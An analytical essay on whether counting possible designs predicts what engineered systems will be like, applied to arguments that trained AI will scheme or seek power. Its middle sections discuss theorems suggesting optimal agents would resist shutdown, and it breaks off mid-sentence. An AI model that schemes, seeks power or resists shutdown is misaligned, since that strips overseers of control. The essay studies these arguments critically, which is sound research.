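# Whether counting possible designs predicts what an engineered system will be like

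## From what most possible designs have to what the built one has

A counting argument about designs uses how common a feature is among the possible ways of making a thing, often an enormous number, to estimate how likely the feature is in the one that somebody builds. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have relied on such arguments because the systems that worry them do not exist yet, so the range of possible systems is one of the few things they can study. But the question of whether the inference works applies to engineered systems in general, and it is easier to examine with ordinary machines than with hypothetical AI systems.

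### Open windows and holes in floors

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave two examples in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in 2020. If each window of an aircraft can be open or closed, most combinations leave at least one open. Most ways of making a floor leave a hole in it. Yet nobody predicts that airliners will fly with open windows or that new office blocks will have holes in their floors.

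The form of argument he objected to has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could build a technology of kind X in many different ways.
2. Most of those ways give X the feature F.
3. Therefore the X that people build will probably have F.

If X is an aircraft and F is having an open window, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Adding windows can make the majority as large as we like. An aircraft with 100 windows has 2^100 combinations of open and closed windows, about 1.3 × 10^30, and all but one have at least one open window.

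Garfinkel's real target was the argument that, because most of the goals a superintelligent system could have would lead it to harm people, the system people build will probably have a harmful goal. Others have since argued in a similar way that training will produce scheming, in which a system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that the longest stretch of the interview explains why he no longer finds the central argument of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still rated AI safety and governance as high priorities in the same note, which is consistent with rejecting the inference, since a person can do that and still worry about the outcome.

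The aircraft example refutes this form of argument as a general rule, but the conclusion could still be true of AI. A defender can reply that aircraft builders know an open window is dangerous and can see at a glance whether one is open, whereas the builders of an AI system may have no comparable view of its goals. That reply seems fair, but it changes the argument, which now depends mainly on what the builders can see and control rather than on the size of the majority of possible designs.

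Garfinkel conceded that the count may have some predictive power. Carelessness is one possible source of it. Suppose that fitters at one factory close the 100 windows one at a time, and each window independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being left open. The chance that at least one stays open is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a second factory, where the slip rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%. Having many windows to close raises the risk in both factories, so the number of faulty combinations has some relevance. But that number is the same in both, so only the slip rate explains why the first factory produces faulty aircraft so much more often.

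### What goes into the inference

The *design space* of a kind of thing is the set of all designs anyone could describe for it. For the window problem, it has 2^100 members. For aircraft as a whole, it would also include wings, engines and materials, and many arrangements that could not fly.

"Most" has no meaning over such a space without a *measure*, a rule that assigns each region of the space a weight. The window count uses the simplest rule, equal weight for every combination. People rarely notice that this is a choice when the list is finite, but it becomes obvious when the space is infinite. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy 2014) treats minds as programs and argues that there are infinitely many of them, because one can copy a mind with a favourite number N, change the number to N + 1, and repeat. The resulting set is countable, meaning its members can be put in a single endless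 list. Equal weights are impossible on such a list, since weights of zero add up to zero and equal weights of any other size add up to infinity. One could count along the list instead, but then the share of minds that favour an even number would depend on the order of the list.

The *base rate over designs* is the share of possible designs, under a given measure, that have the feature. For open windows, with all designs weighted equally, it is 1 − 1/2^100. In a counting argument, this number, or a rough impression of it, serves as a guide to the probability that the actual product has the feature.

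The actual product, however, comes from a process that has a *generator*, the part that proposes candidate designs. For an airliner, this is a team of engineers who start from the drawings of earlier airliners, in which the cabin windows do not open, so they never consider most of the 2^100 combinations. *Selection* is any step that keeps some candidates and drops others because of how they perform. One example is a pressure test on the finished cabin, after which the maker reworks or scraps a leaking aircraft. A *constraint* is a physical, logical or functional requirement that rules out some possible designs regardless of what anyone prefers. A cabin with an open window cannot hold its pressure at cruising altitude. If the aircraft must carry passengers there in a pressurised cabin, this rules out every combination except the one with all windows closed, even if no inspector ever checks.

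A little notation makes the gap plain. Let m(d) be the weight that the measure gives to design d, and let q(d) be the probability that the whole process, with its generator, selection and constraints, ends in d. Then

- the base rate of F is the sum of m(d) over all designs that have F;
- the probability that the product has F is the sum of q(d) over the same designs.

A counting argument substitutes m for q. This is harmless if the process draws designs in proportion to the measure, as it would if the fitters tossed a fair coin at each window, or if the two sums agree for F, however much m and q differ elsewhere. Anyone who makes the argument has to give a reason to think that one of these conditions holds. A person who knew only the number of windows on an aircraft might use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of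 them, but most people who discuss a real technology know more about it than that.

### Some, most, and the one that people build

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three claims about a feature F:

- *Possibility*: some possible design has F.
- *Majority*: most possible designs, under a stated measure, have F.
- *Prediction*: the design that people build will have F, or probably will.

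Most possible aircraft designs have at least one window open, but the prediction that the built aircraft will have one open is false. A larger majority would not help. As long as one possible design lacks a feature, a process could exist that always produces that design, so the feature's base rate cannot settle whether the product will have it unless every possible design does. Rarity does not show that a design won't be built either, since everybody expects a fully closed aircraft even though it is as rare as a design in this space can be.

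If *every* possible design has F, then whatever people build will have F, no matter who builds it or how. Only a universal claim like this gives a prediction without facts about the process, so a forecaster who lacks those facts has good reason to want one. Constraints sometimes support such claims, but the best-known essay on the space of minds is a warning against making them.

### The space of possible minds

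The idea of a space of minds predates the dispute over counting. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published an essay, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman observed that "behaving systems" include more than one sort of mind, and he expected the space to have many discontinuities rather than form a continuum or a simple split between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, which he called the descriptive level, and then to explore how different virtual machines (computing systems considered apart from the hardware that runs them) explain the results, which he called the exploratory level.

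Sloman later restated the programme in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, urging researchers to look beyond adult human minds to many kinds, natural and artificial, and to study the sets of requirements, or niches, that each kind meets. Studying what sorts of mind there could be, and what each would be suited to, doesn't require a measure over them. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credits Sloman with the phrase and takes it to cover the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial ones, forms that could have evolved but never did, and every way in which people might build AI. This list doesn't indicate which parts of the space are likely to be occupied.

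Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the idea of a design space more polemically. People kept asking him what AIs would be like. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he called this a trick question, because people who ask it assume that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. Humans share a brain architecture, but two AI designs, he wrote, might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He drew minds in general as a sphere, with all of humanity as a tiny dot inside it. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than people but would still be recognisably people, and around that is a larger volume of the posthuman minds they might grow into. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection as a process outside the sphere of minds.

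Yudkowsky's stated moral for this picture was to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". That is different from predicting that an AI will land far from the human dot because the dot is tiny and the sphere is huge. He supported the moral by counting the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. Any claim that all such minds do something has about two to the trillionth power chances of being false, and any claim that at least one does something has as many chances of being true. One should therefore hesitate to say that all minds do a thing, or that none do.

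Yudkowsky's arithmetic counts bit strings, but he used it only to draw a lesson about "all" and "some" possible minds, not about most of them or the one somebody will build. He defends possibility claims and argues against universal ones. That is weaker than a prediction, and it makes prediction harder in one respect, because only a universal claim about the space of possible minds would support a forecast without further facts. He advised discussing what happens as a causal result of a particular mind's makeup, because somewhere in the space another mind does it differently.

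Commenters on the essay objected even to the modest version. One pointed out that the argument is persuasive when a property corresponds to a particular bit of the specification, but much less so for higher-level properties. For example, no mind of a trillion bits can work out, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. That generalisation has two to the trillionth power chances to fail, but it never will, because a theorem of logic covers every case. The objection seems right, and it is an early appeal to constraints in this debate, since it relies on the fact that a large number of possibilities is not a large number of independent trials. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to logically consistent properties, which weakens the objection but doesn't quite remove it. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, accepted that the space of minds is very large but rejected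 one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, the enzyme ATP synthase, which is nearly the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Goetz argued that shared parts show little about how similar the wholes are, since the same Lego bricks can make very different things.

LessWrong's *Mind design space*, an entry that defines the term as the configuration space of possible minds, notes that one can say a lot about a random human with high probability, such as that the person has standard emotions and senses and speaks a language. The entry traces such traits to adaptation pressures in the ancestral environment. These successful predictions come from knowledge of the process that produced human minds. Human traits are presumably rare in the design space on almost any measure, but that doesn't make the predictions less reliable.

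*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) opens with a similar picture. Human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster within the space of all possible minds, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it. Bostrom then argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A very capable system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

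Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each will be among real systems. He describes intelligence and goals as axes along which possible agents can "freely vary", which a careless reader could take to mean that each new system draws its goal at random. Bostrom notes in a footnote that logical possibility does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

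Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a system will pursue. If the designers are competent, one can predict that it will pursue the goal they intended. If they copy a human brain in detail, the copy may inherit human motives. Both predictions rest on facts about how the system was made. The third way relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent towards a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is close to a claim about most possible agents, and Bostrom puts it more strongly in places, writing of aims that "almost any" intelligent agent would be likely to pursue. Applying the thesis to a particular future system still requires assuming that the system's goal will fall within that wide range, and the width of the range does not by itself give the probability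 that it will.

Bostrom also claims in the paper that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This claim is about how hard each is to build, and therefore about the generator, so it could be true even if simple goals took up a negligible part of the space of minds. It is also much closer to a forecast than orthogonality is. Predicting the character of a future system from the space of minds requires claims of this kind, and the same is true of aircraft and floors. What must we know about a process before we can use a count of designs to predict anything about its product?

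## How the count depends on the way designs are described

A count of designs runs into trouble even before anyone asks about the process that makes them, because the number depends on how we describe the designs. Take the aircraft with 100 windows again. Suppose we know nothing about aircraft and want the probability that every window is closed. We could list the possibilities in any of these ways and give each item on the list an equal share:

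- *By configuration.* Only one of the 2^100 combinations has every window closed, so the probability is about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30.
- *By number of open windows.* The number can be anything from 0 to 100, which makes 101 possibilities. The probability is 1 in 101, just under 1%.
- *By decision.* Either the builders seal the cabin or they don't. The probability is 1 in 2.

Each list is complete and has no overlaps, and a sealed cabin is the same event on all of them. Yet the largest answer is more than 10^29 times the smallest. On the third list, only half of the possibilities include an open window, rather than most of them.

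### The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

All three calculations apply the principle of indifference, but the principle doesn't include a rule for what counts as one possibility.

Counting the finest list of designs doesn't solve the problem, because there is no finest list. Having exactly 50 windows open covers about 10^29 different configurations, but we can always split those further, since a window can be open by one centimetre or by two. If each window has ten open positions and one closed position, the probability of a sealed cabin falls to 1 in 11^100.

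In other cases, no description is finer than the alternatives. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we spread our probability evenly over edge lengths, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. Such a cube has a face of 1 cm² or less, and faces range up to 4 cm², so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. Its volume is 1 cm³ or less, and volumes range up to 8 cm³, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. Each edge length corresponds to exactly one area and one volume, so none of these descriptions groups together cubes that another separates.

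The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed an older paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and someone draws a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick two random points on the circumference and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
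- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

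Someone could build a machine for each method of choosing a chord, and each machine would produce long chords at a different rate. Bertrand's question has no single answer because "at random" could describe any of the machines.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, used paradoxes of this kind against the claim that training will probably produce scheming AI systems. They pointed out that coins and dice, which make the principle of indifference look sound, are designed or chosen because they give equal chances. The principle fails even for a die if we describe its position in more detail, because giving equal probability to every orientation in space implies that the die will nearly always come to rest at a tilt. Belrose and Pope concluded that the principle is invalid in general, and they take most philosophers to agree.

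### Huemer's repair

Michael Huemer, a philosopher whom Belrose and Pope quote but do not follow, tried to save the principle of indifference in his book *Paradox Lost*. He proposed that if X explains Y, we must derive the initial probabilities for Y from those for X, so we apply indifference only to X, the more basic variable. In the cube factory, if a worker sets the edge length on a dial, which determines the volume, we should spread our probability evenly over lengths. If the worker instead measures out a volume of metal and casts it, we should spread our probability evenly over volumes.

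For the windows, we have to find what explains their positions, which differs between imaginary aircraft. If one lever closes every window at once, the lever explains the state of each window, and indifference about the lever gives a probability of 1/2 that all 100 are closed. If 100 fitters each see to one window without consulting one another, and nothing further back explains what they do, indifference about each fitter gives 1/2^100. If a single fitter sees to all the windows and leaves each one open with a fixed but unknown probability p, the basic variable is p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that all 100 windows are closed is the average of (1 − p)^100 over that range, which is 1/101. Every number of open windows from 0 to 100 then has the same probability.

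So Huemer's rule gives each of the original answers for some way of building aircraft. This explains why the answers differ, so it isn't a flaw in the rule. But someone who knows nothing about the process can't tell what explains what, so the rule gives them little help. People who do know the process can usually trace the explanation further back. For example, somebody pulls the lever because the passengers need to breathe. Once we include facts like that, we hardly need the principle of indifference.

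The choice of list also affects what we can learn from evidence. Suppose an inspector finds the first 99 windows closed. If all configurations had equal weight at the start, the last window is still as likely to be open as closed. With the unknown slip rate, the probability that it is closed is 100/101, and with the lever it is certain to be closed. Giving configurations equal weight therefore amounts to a firm belief that each window's state is independent of the others, even though it may look like a cautious choice for someone who knows nothing about the windows.

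### Antipredictions

Still, people sometimes have to act before they know the facts about the process, and they will have an opinion even if they decline to count. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a news story about a new lottery in Australia. An interviewer asked a man in the street for his odds of winning, and he said "Fifty-fifty," since either he would win or he wouldn't. He had applied the principle of indifference to two outcomes, although winning covers a single combination of balls and losing covers all the millions of others.

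Yudkowsky calls the statement "you won't win the lottery" an *antiprediction*. It follows from spreading probability thinly over all the combinations. It sounds like a confident forecast that needs evidence only because people pay so much attention to one small part of the range. His claim that aliens won't look like humans is also an antiprediction, because two arms, two legs and five fingers per hand are a tiny part of the space of body plans. So is his claim that aliens won't have a sense of humour.

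The best case for counting when we don't know the process is that it can correct our habits of attention, which also weight possibilities, usually badly. The man in the street knew no more about the process than a person who counts combinations, and he did much worse.

Counting combinations works unusually well for the lottery, though, because the organisers built a machine to make them equally likely. We have no similar reason to think that all possible alien bodies are equally likely. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that useful traits will turn up often in new kinds of mind, so humour in humans is some reason to expect it elsewhere. Another replied that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problems humour solves. They were now arguing about what evolution tends to produce rather than how many designs are possible.

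Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI able to improve itself rapidly would go from below human ability to far above it in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or in more than 10^19. At two billion operations per second, that means less than six days or more than about 160 years. His reason was that the region between is not wide compared with the range he had in mind, which runs from the Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds) to the age of the universe. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the story.

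If we spread probability evenly over the powers of ten in that range, the chance that the change falls in the gap between six days and 160 years is about 7%. If we spread it evenly over seconds, the chance is about 1 in 90 million. The antiprediction that the change won't fall in the gap is therefore likely to be true on both measures. The stronger claim, that the change will take less than six days, has a probability of about 80% on the first measure and about 1 in 900 billion on the second. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for it, that a faster AI would overtake any slow one. A forecaster who started from how long past engineering projects took would reject even the claim about the gap, since most of them took between a week and a century.

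### Counting the measures

A defender of counting can say that we don't need to know the right measure if a feature is rare on all the plausible ones. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defended the argument about AI this way, agreeing that some measure is always necessary but arguing that most goals differ from human values on every measure that seems reasonable.

A forum post of May 2026 took up the same dispute, using Bertrand's paradox to argue that a question about the goals of a "random" superintelligent system has no answer until someone specifies how the sampling works. A reader replied that there are many ways to spread our uncertainty over possible minds, and that almost none of them give a high probability to minds that value human happiness. The author answered that the reader was now counting ways to spread uncertainty instead of designs, and that this count is open to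 the same objection.

Whether this answer succeeds depends on the word "almost". Suppose that we take several measures m1, m2 and so on seriously, and that we have confidence c1, c2 and so on in each, adding up to 1. Our overall probability for a feature F is

c1 × m1(F) + c2 × m2(F) + …

If F has a share below one in a million on *every* measure in the sum, then its overall probability is below one in a million however we divide our confidence. This argument doesn't involve counting measures, and the author's answer doesn't refute it. But if F is rare on almost every measure, the exceptions may determine its overall probability. Somebody who has 99% confidence in the count of window configurations and 1% in the single decision whether to seal the cabin should give a sealed cabin a probability of about 0.5%. That is more than 10^27 times its probability based on the configurations alone,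 and practically all of it comes from the measure given 1%. Adding a thousand more measures on which sealed cabins are rare would make no difference unless some of that 1% should go to them.

So the defender has to show that no credible measure gives F a large share. The reader in the May 2026 discussion tried to do this by imagining a gigantic neural network and every possible setting of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, but the reader argued that only an extremely small fraction of those systems would be friendly. We would have to put a lot of very specific information into the measure, on this argument, to make friendly ones likely.

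The author replied with an example from biology. Among all the organisms that DNA could produce that are at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author supposed that very few would have legs and most would be blobs of brain or of something that does a brain's work. By that count, legs should be very rare among creatures smarter than a mouse, but most of those we know have them. The process that produced these animals contained the specific information that makes legs likely, and nobody had to add it by hand.

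This argument has force however many blobs there are. Even so, the reader had a good point about betting. Suppose someone offered a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, against one cent if it does, and only the payment was at stake. Almost anybody would accept, and accepting implies at least a rough probability. The author conceded this but was still reluctant to bet at close to even odds. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author also allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, though they provide less when the count is further from how people train these systems.

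### A count that survives renaming

A standard way to avoid arbitrary measures in mathematics is to look for a result that stays the same when we relabel the possibilities. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves such a result about goals. The paper examines the claim by Bostrom and others that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power.

They modelled the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each action leading to other states. A *reward function* represents the goal by assigning a number to every state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

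A small example shows how the argument works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state called "off", which it can never leave. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, where it can choose to stay permanently in a library or in a garden. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state where it ends up matters. Any three different rewards, say 10, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the off state, the library and the garden in six ways. The agent does best by going left in the two cases where the off state gets the 10, and by going right in the other four.

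The set of all such reassignments of a reward function is its *orbit*. When Turner and colleagues claim that something holds for most reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members favour it as oppose it. The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If going left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the off state and the library produces one under which going right is strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many members of the orbit favour going right as favour going left.

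This is more careful than an ordinary counting argument because we don't have to decide whether rewards of 10, 4 and 1 are more likely than rewards of 7, 6 and 0. The majority result is the same in both orbits. The theorem covers every reward function and every probability distribution over reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also needed a definition of power, and they chose the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

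power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of the state itself, V(s) is the best total reward the agent can collect starting from there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how heavily future rewards count. The average runs over some distribution of reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. The junction has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Going right therefore seeks power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

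For agents that maximise average reward, the paper proves that optimal policies tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has the larger set of patterns the agent can settle into. In the video game Pac-Man, moving towards a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. The paper draws the same conclusion about shutdown, and suggests that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

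For any particular resting place, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. A robot with one of these reward functions will tend not to idle forever at that spot on the floor. Shutdown is special only because the robot can't pass through it on the way to another place, so the robot has to avoid shutdown altogether.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that policies are exactly optimal and that environments have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. It also requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other, which the authors admit is hard to satisfy in some versions of the result. They expected the main conclusions to carry over to imperfect, learned policies, but left this for later work.

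More importantly, the vote gives every member of an orbit equal weight. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote and add that we might expect people to specify some members more often than others. They avoid choosing a measure across orbits but still use one within each orbit. In the example, the theorem establishes that four of the six assignments favour going right. It does not follow that the probability of going right is two in three, unless we think the designers were equally likely to choose each of the six.

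The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the agent can shut down in any of three rooms, and we count these as three different states. Left now leads to three resting places and right to two. If the five have different rewards, going left is best for three-fifths of the orbit, so the result favours shutdown. The person who builds the model decides whether being off in the kitchen and being off in the hall are one state or two. Renaming the states doesn't affect the theorem's result, but dividing them differently can. The same problem arose in choosing whether to count configurations or numbers of open windows.

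The theorem's link between power and optimal action needs a proof, because it does not follow from defining power as whatever helps an agent with its goals. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample. In one small environment with uniform rewards, moving north leads to a state with power 3/4, and moving northeast leads to one with power 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and northeast with probability 2/3, because seeking power there is a detour for most goals.

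### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea of convergence. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and granted, for the sake of argument, that we should treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He represented a set of desires as a function that gives each possible world a number for how much Sia likes it. On his definition of a random draw, every world has the same expected number, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

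Gallow showed that in a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is consistent with the result of Turner and colleagues, because the advantage of going right at the fork came entirely from being able to choose later. If going right led instead to a coin toss between the library and the garden, with no further choice for the agent, it would lose its advantage, because the average of two random draws is as likely to be above a third draw as below it.

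Gallow did find three biases that hold even with random desires:

1. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
2. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
3. It is more likely to make choices that allow more choices afterwards.

The last of these is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. Gallow denied that it amounts to a drive for survival or power, since the choice that leaves more options later can also be the one that risks death. Suppose that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so Sia will probably play if it picks a plan and sticks to it.

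Gallow also found no bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own intelligence. If anything, an agent that makes itself smarter leaves more to chance, because it can't know what it will decide afterwards. His results support only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

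Gallow's objection to the theorem itself is that it limits what the agent can care about. He calls a decision *small-world* if different acts could lead to the same outcome, so that the outcome's description leaves out how the agent got there. In a *grand-world* decision, every outcome includes the act that led to it. He classed the model of Turner and colleagues as small-world and argued that real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, and a model shouldn't rule that preference out in advance. He proved that in a grand-world decision with n options, random desires give every option a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three options.

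A defender of the theorem could enlarge the states so that each one records the agent's whole history. We would then count possible histories instead of resting places, and options that lead to more histories would be favoured, much as in Gallow's third bias. But this redefines the states again, and that can change which option is favoured. Gallow's own method has a similar weakness, as he partly recognised. He wrote that he knew of a natural way to spread probability over desires, but not over the decisions that Sia might face. His assumption that desires for different worlds are independent also resembles the equal weighting of window configurations. An agent that likes one world probably likes others very similar to it, so a measure that treats these desires as independent is hardly neutral.

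David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objected to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. He noted that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity needs to show that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful for many goals, or even that many agents will pursue some of it, isn't enough. Thorstad maintained that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the stronger claim.

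The obvious reply to the bank example is that a reward function can include scruples. An agent that hates robbery gives low rewards to states in which it has robbed somebody, and the theorem already counts that agent's reward function. But this reply helps Thorstad as much as his opponents, because whether real agents will have scruples then depends on which members of the orbit people build. Keeping a library and a garden within reach is also far less than taking over the world, and on this question of degree Turner and colleagues are close to Thorstad. They wrote that they did not yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

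They also acknowledged that counting reward functions has limits. Without prior information, they argued, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of the theorem, but we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They still worried that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. How hard it is depends on where designers get their candidate reward functions and how they check them, and the model includes neither.

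## How the source of candidate designs weights the possibilities

A generator rarely gives every design an equal chance, even when nobody prefers one design to another. It usually works on instructions for a design rather than the design itself. Mutation changes letters in a genome, an engineer changes lines on a drawing, and neural network training changes a long list of numbers. Many instructions can produce the same design, so a generator that treats all instructions alike can produce some designs far more often than others.

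Suppose a machine reads a string of three digits, each 0 or 1, and bends a piece of wire accordingly. The string 000 produces a ring, 111 produces a hook, and the other six strings leave the wire straight, as a rod. The base rate of rods is 1/3 if we count shapes and 3/4 if we count strings. Someone who feeds the machine random strings will get a rod three times in four, so counting strings gives the right base rate for that person.

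The operator might instead change one digit of the previous string at each step, much as mutation does. From the ring, every change gives a rod. From a rod, two of the three changes leave it a rod, and the third gives a ring or a hook, depending on the string. So the next shape depends heavily on the current one. Over a long series of random changes, though, all eight strings come up equally often, and the wire is a rod three-quarters of the time.

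I chose the 6:1:1 ratio in this example for convenience, but there is a reason to expect lopsided ratios in general. Manrubia and Cuesta (2017), in *Distribution of genotype network sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps*, modelled sequences in which a design fixes the letters at some positions and leaves the others free. With four letters and 20 positions, a design that fixes 5 positions has 4^15 sequences, or about a billion, while a design that fixes 15 has 4^5, or 1,024. But there are about a million times as many ways to fill 15 positions as to fill 5, so designs that fix 15 are about a million times as numerous. In the simplest version of the model, the two groups take up equal numbers of sequences. A sequence drawn at random from the two groups combined is therefore equally likely to give either kind of design, even though almost all the designs fix 15 positions.

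### RNA counted by sequence and by shape

RNA is a real case in which researchers can count both the instructions and the designs. It is a chain of units of four types, written A, C, G and U, and the sequence of these letters is the instruction. Some RNA encodes proteins, but *non-coding* RNA does other jobs in the cell, and how well it does them depends partly on how the chain folds. Units in one part of the chain bond with units in another, and the pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure or shape, is the design. Programs can predict a shape from a sequence by looking for the fold with the lowest energy.

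RNA chains of 20 units have 4^20 possible sequences, about 1.1 × 10^12, which fold into 11,219 shapes. One of these shapes, a chain with no bonds, has a base rate of 1 in 11,219 if we count shapes, but about 1 in 3 if we count sequences. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, examined 11,050 fruit-fly RNAs of this length from fRNAdb, a database of functional RNA, and found that about 34% fold into the shape with no bonds.

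That match is less impressive than it looks, because it isn't clear how many of these small RNAs need a particular shape to do their jobs. The paper's main comparison left out the unbonded chains and covered lengths from 20 to 126. Dingle and colleagues compared natural RNA with two imaginary populations, one that gives every sequence the same probability and one that gives every shape the same probability. They looked at four features:

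- the number of sequences that fold into the molecule's shape;
- the number of stems, which are unbroken runs of bonded pairs;
- mutational robustness, the share of single-letter changes that leave the shape as it was;
- the number of bonds.

On the first three, natural RNA closely resembled random sequences and was far from the average over shapes. At length 55, for example, random sequences fold into shapes with about four stems on average, and natural RNA was close to that, while the average over all possible shapes is nine or ten. Natural RNA also had slightly more bonds than random sequences, which the paper interprets as a sign of selection for stability.

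RNA molecules 55 nucleotides long have about 4 × 10^12 possible shapes. Roughly three-quarters of the sequences fold into one-thousandth of those shapes, and roughly three-quarters of the natural structures belong to the same thousandth. A forecaster who counted sequences would have been about right without knowing anything about what natural selection favours, whereas counting shapes would have led them to expect molecules with far too many stems.

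These results concern the overall spread of each feature. It is harder to predict how common each particular shape is, and exact shapes seldom recur in a database. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) therefore grouped shapes into broader classes that ignore details such as loop length. They used a larger database, RNAcentral, and drew up to five million random sequences for each of six lengths between 40 and 126. The natural molecules fell into 225 classes, counted separately for each length, and 224 of these appeared in the random samples. At length 126, natural molecules occupied 68 classes out of roughly 10^12 possible ones.

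Classes that were common in the database also tended to be common among random sequences. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two frequencies ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. One exception, the class that includes the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, was more common in the database than expected from the random samples, perhaps because researchers have studied it so much.

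The agreement is weaker for longer molecules. In *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, Ghaddar and Dingle (2023) drew 30,000 random sequences at each of four lengths and found a correlation of 0.94 at length 100, 0.79 at length 300 and 0.44 at length 400. They attributed the last figure to noisy data, since longer chains have so many possible shapes that few recur. That is plausible, but the figure is also consistent with a larger role for selection. For chains of up to 3,000 units, they compared counts of structural features instead. On the two features they could estimate over all possible shapes, natural RNA was again much closer to random sequences than to that estimate.

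### The arrival of the frequent

The count does surprisingly well given that it ignores selection and that evolution doesn't draw sequences at random. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) points out that evolution starts from a particular molecule and alters it step by step, and that such a local search need not resemble a random draw from the whole space.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, offered an explanation based on how long a population takes to discover a new shape. In a varied population, the median time in generations is

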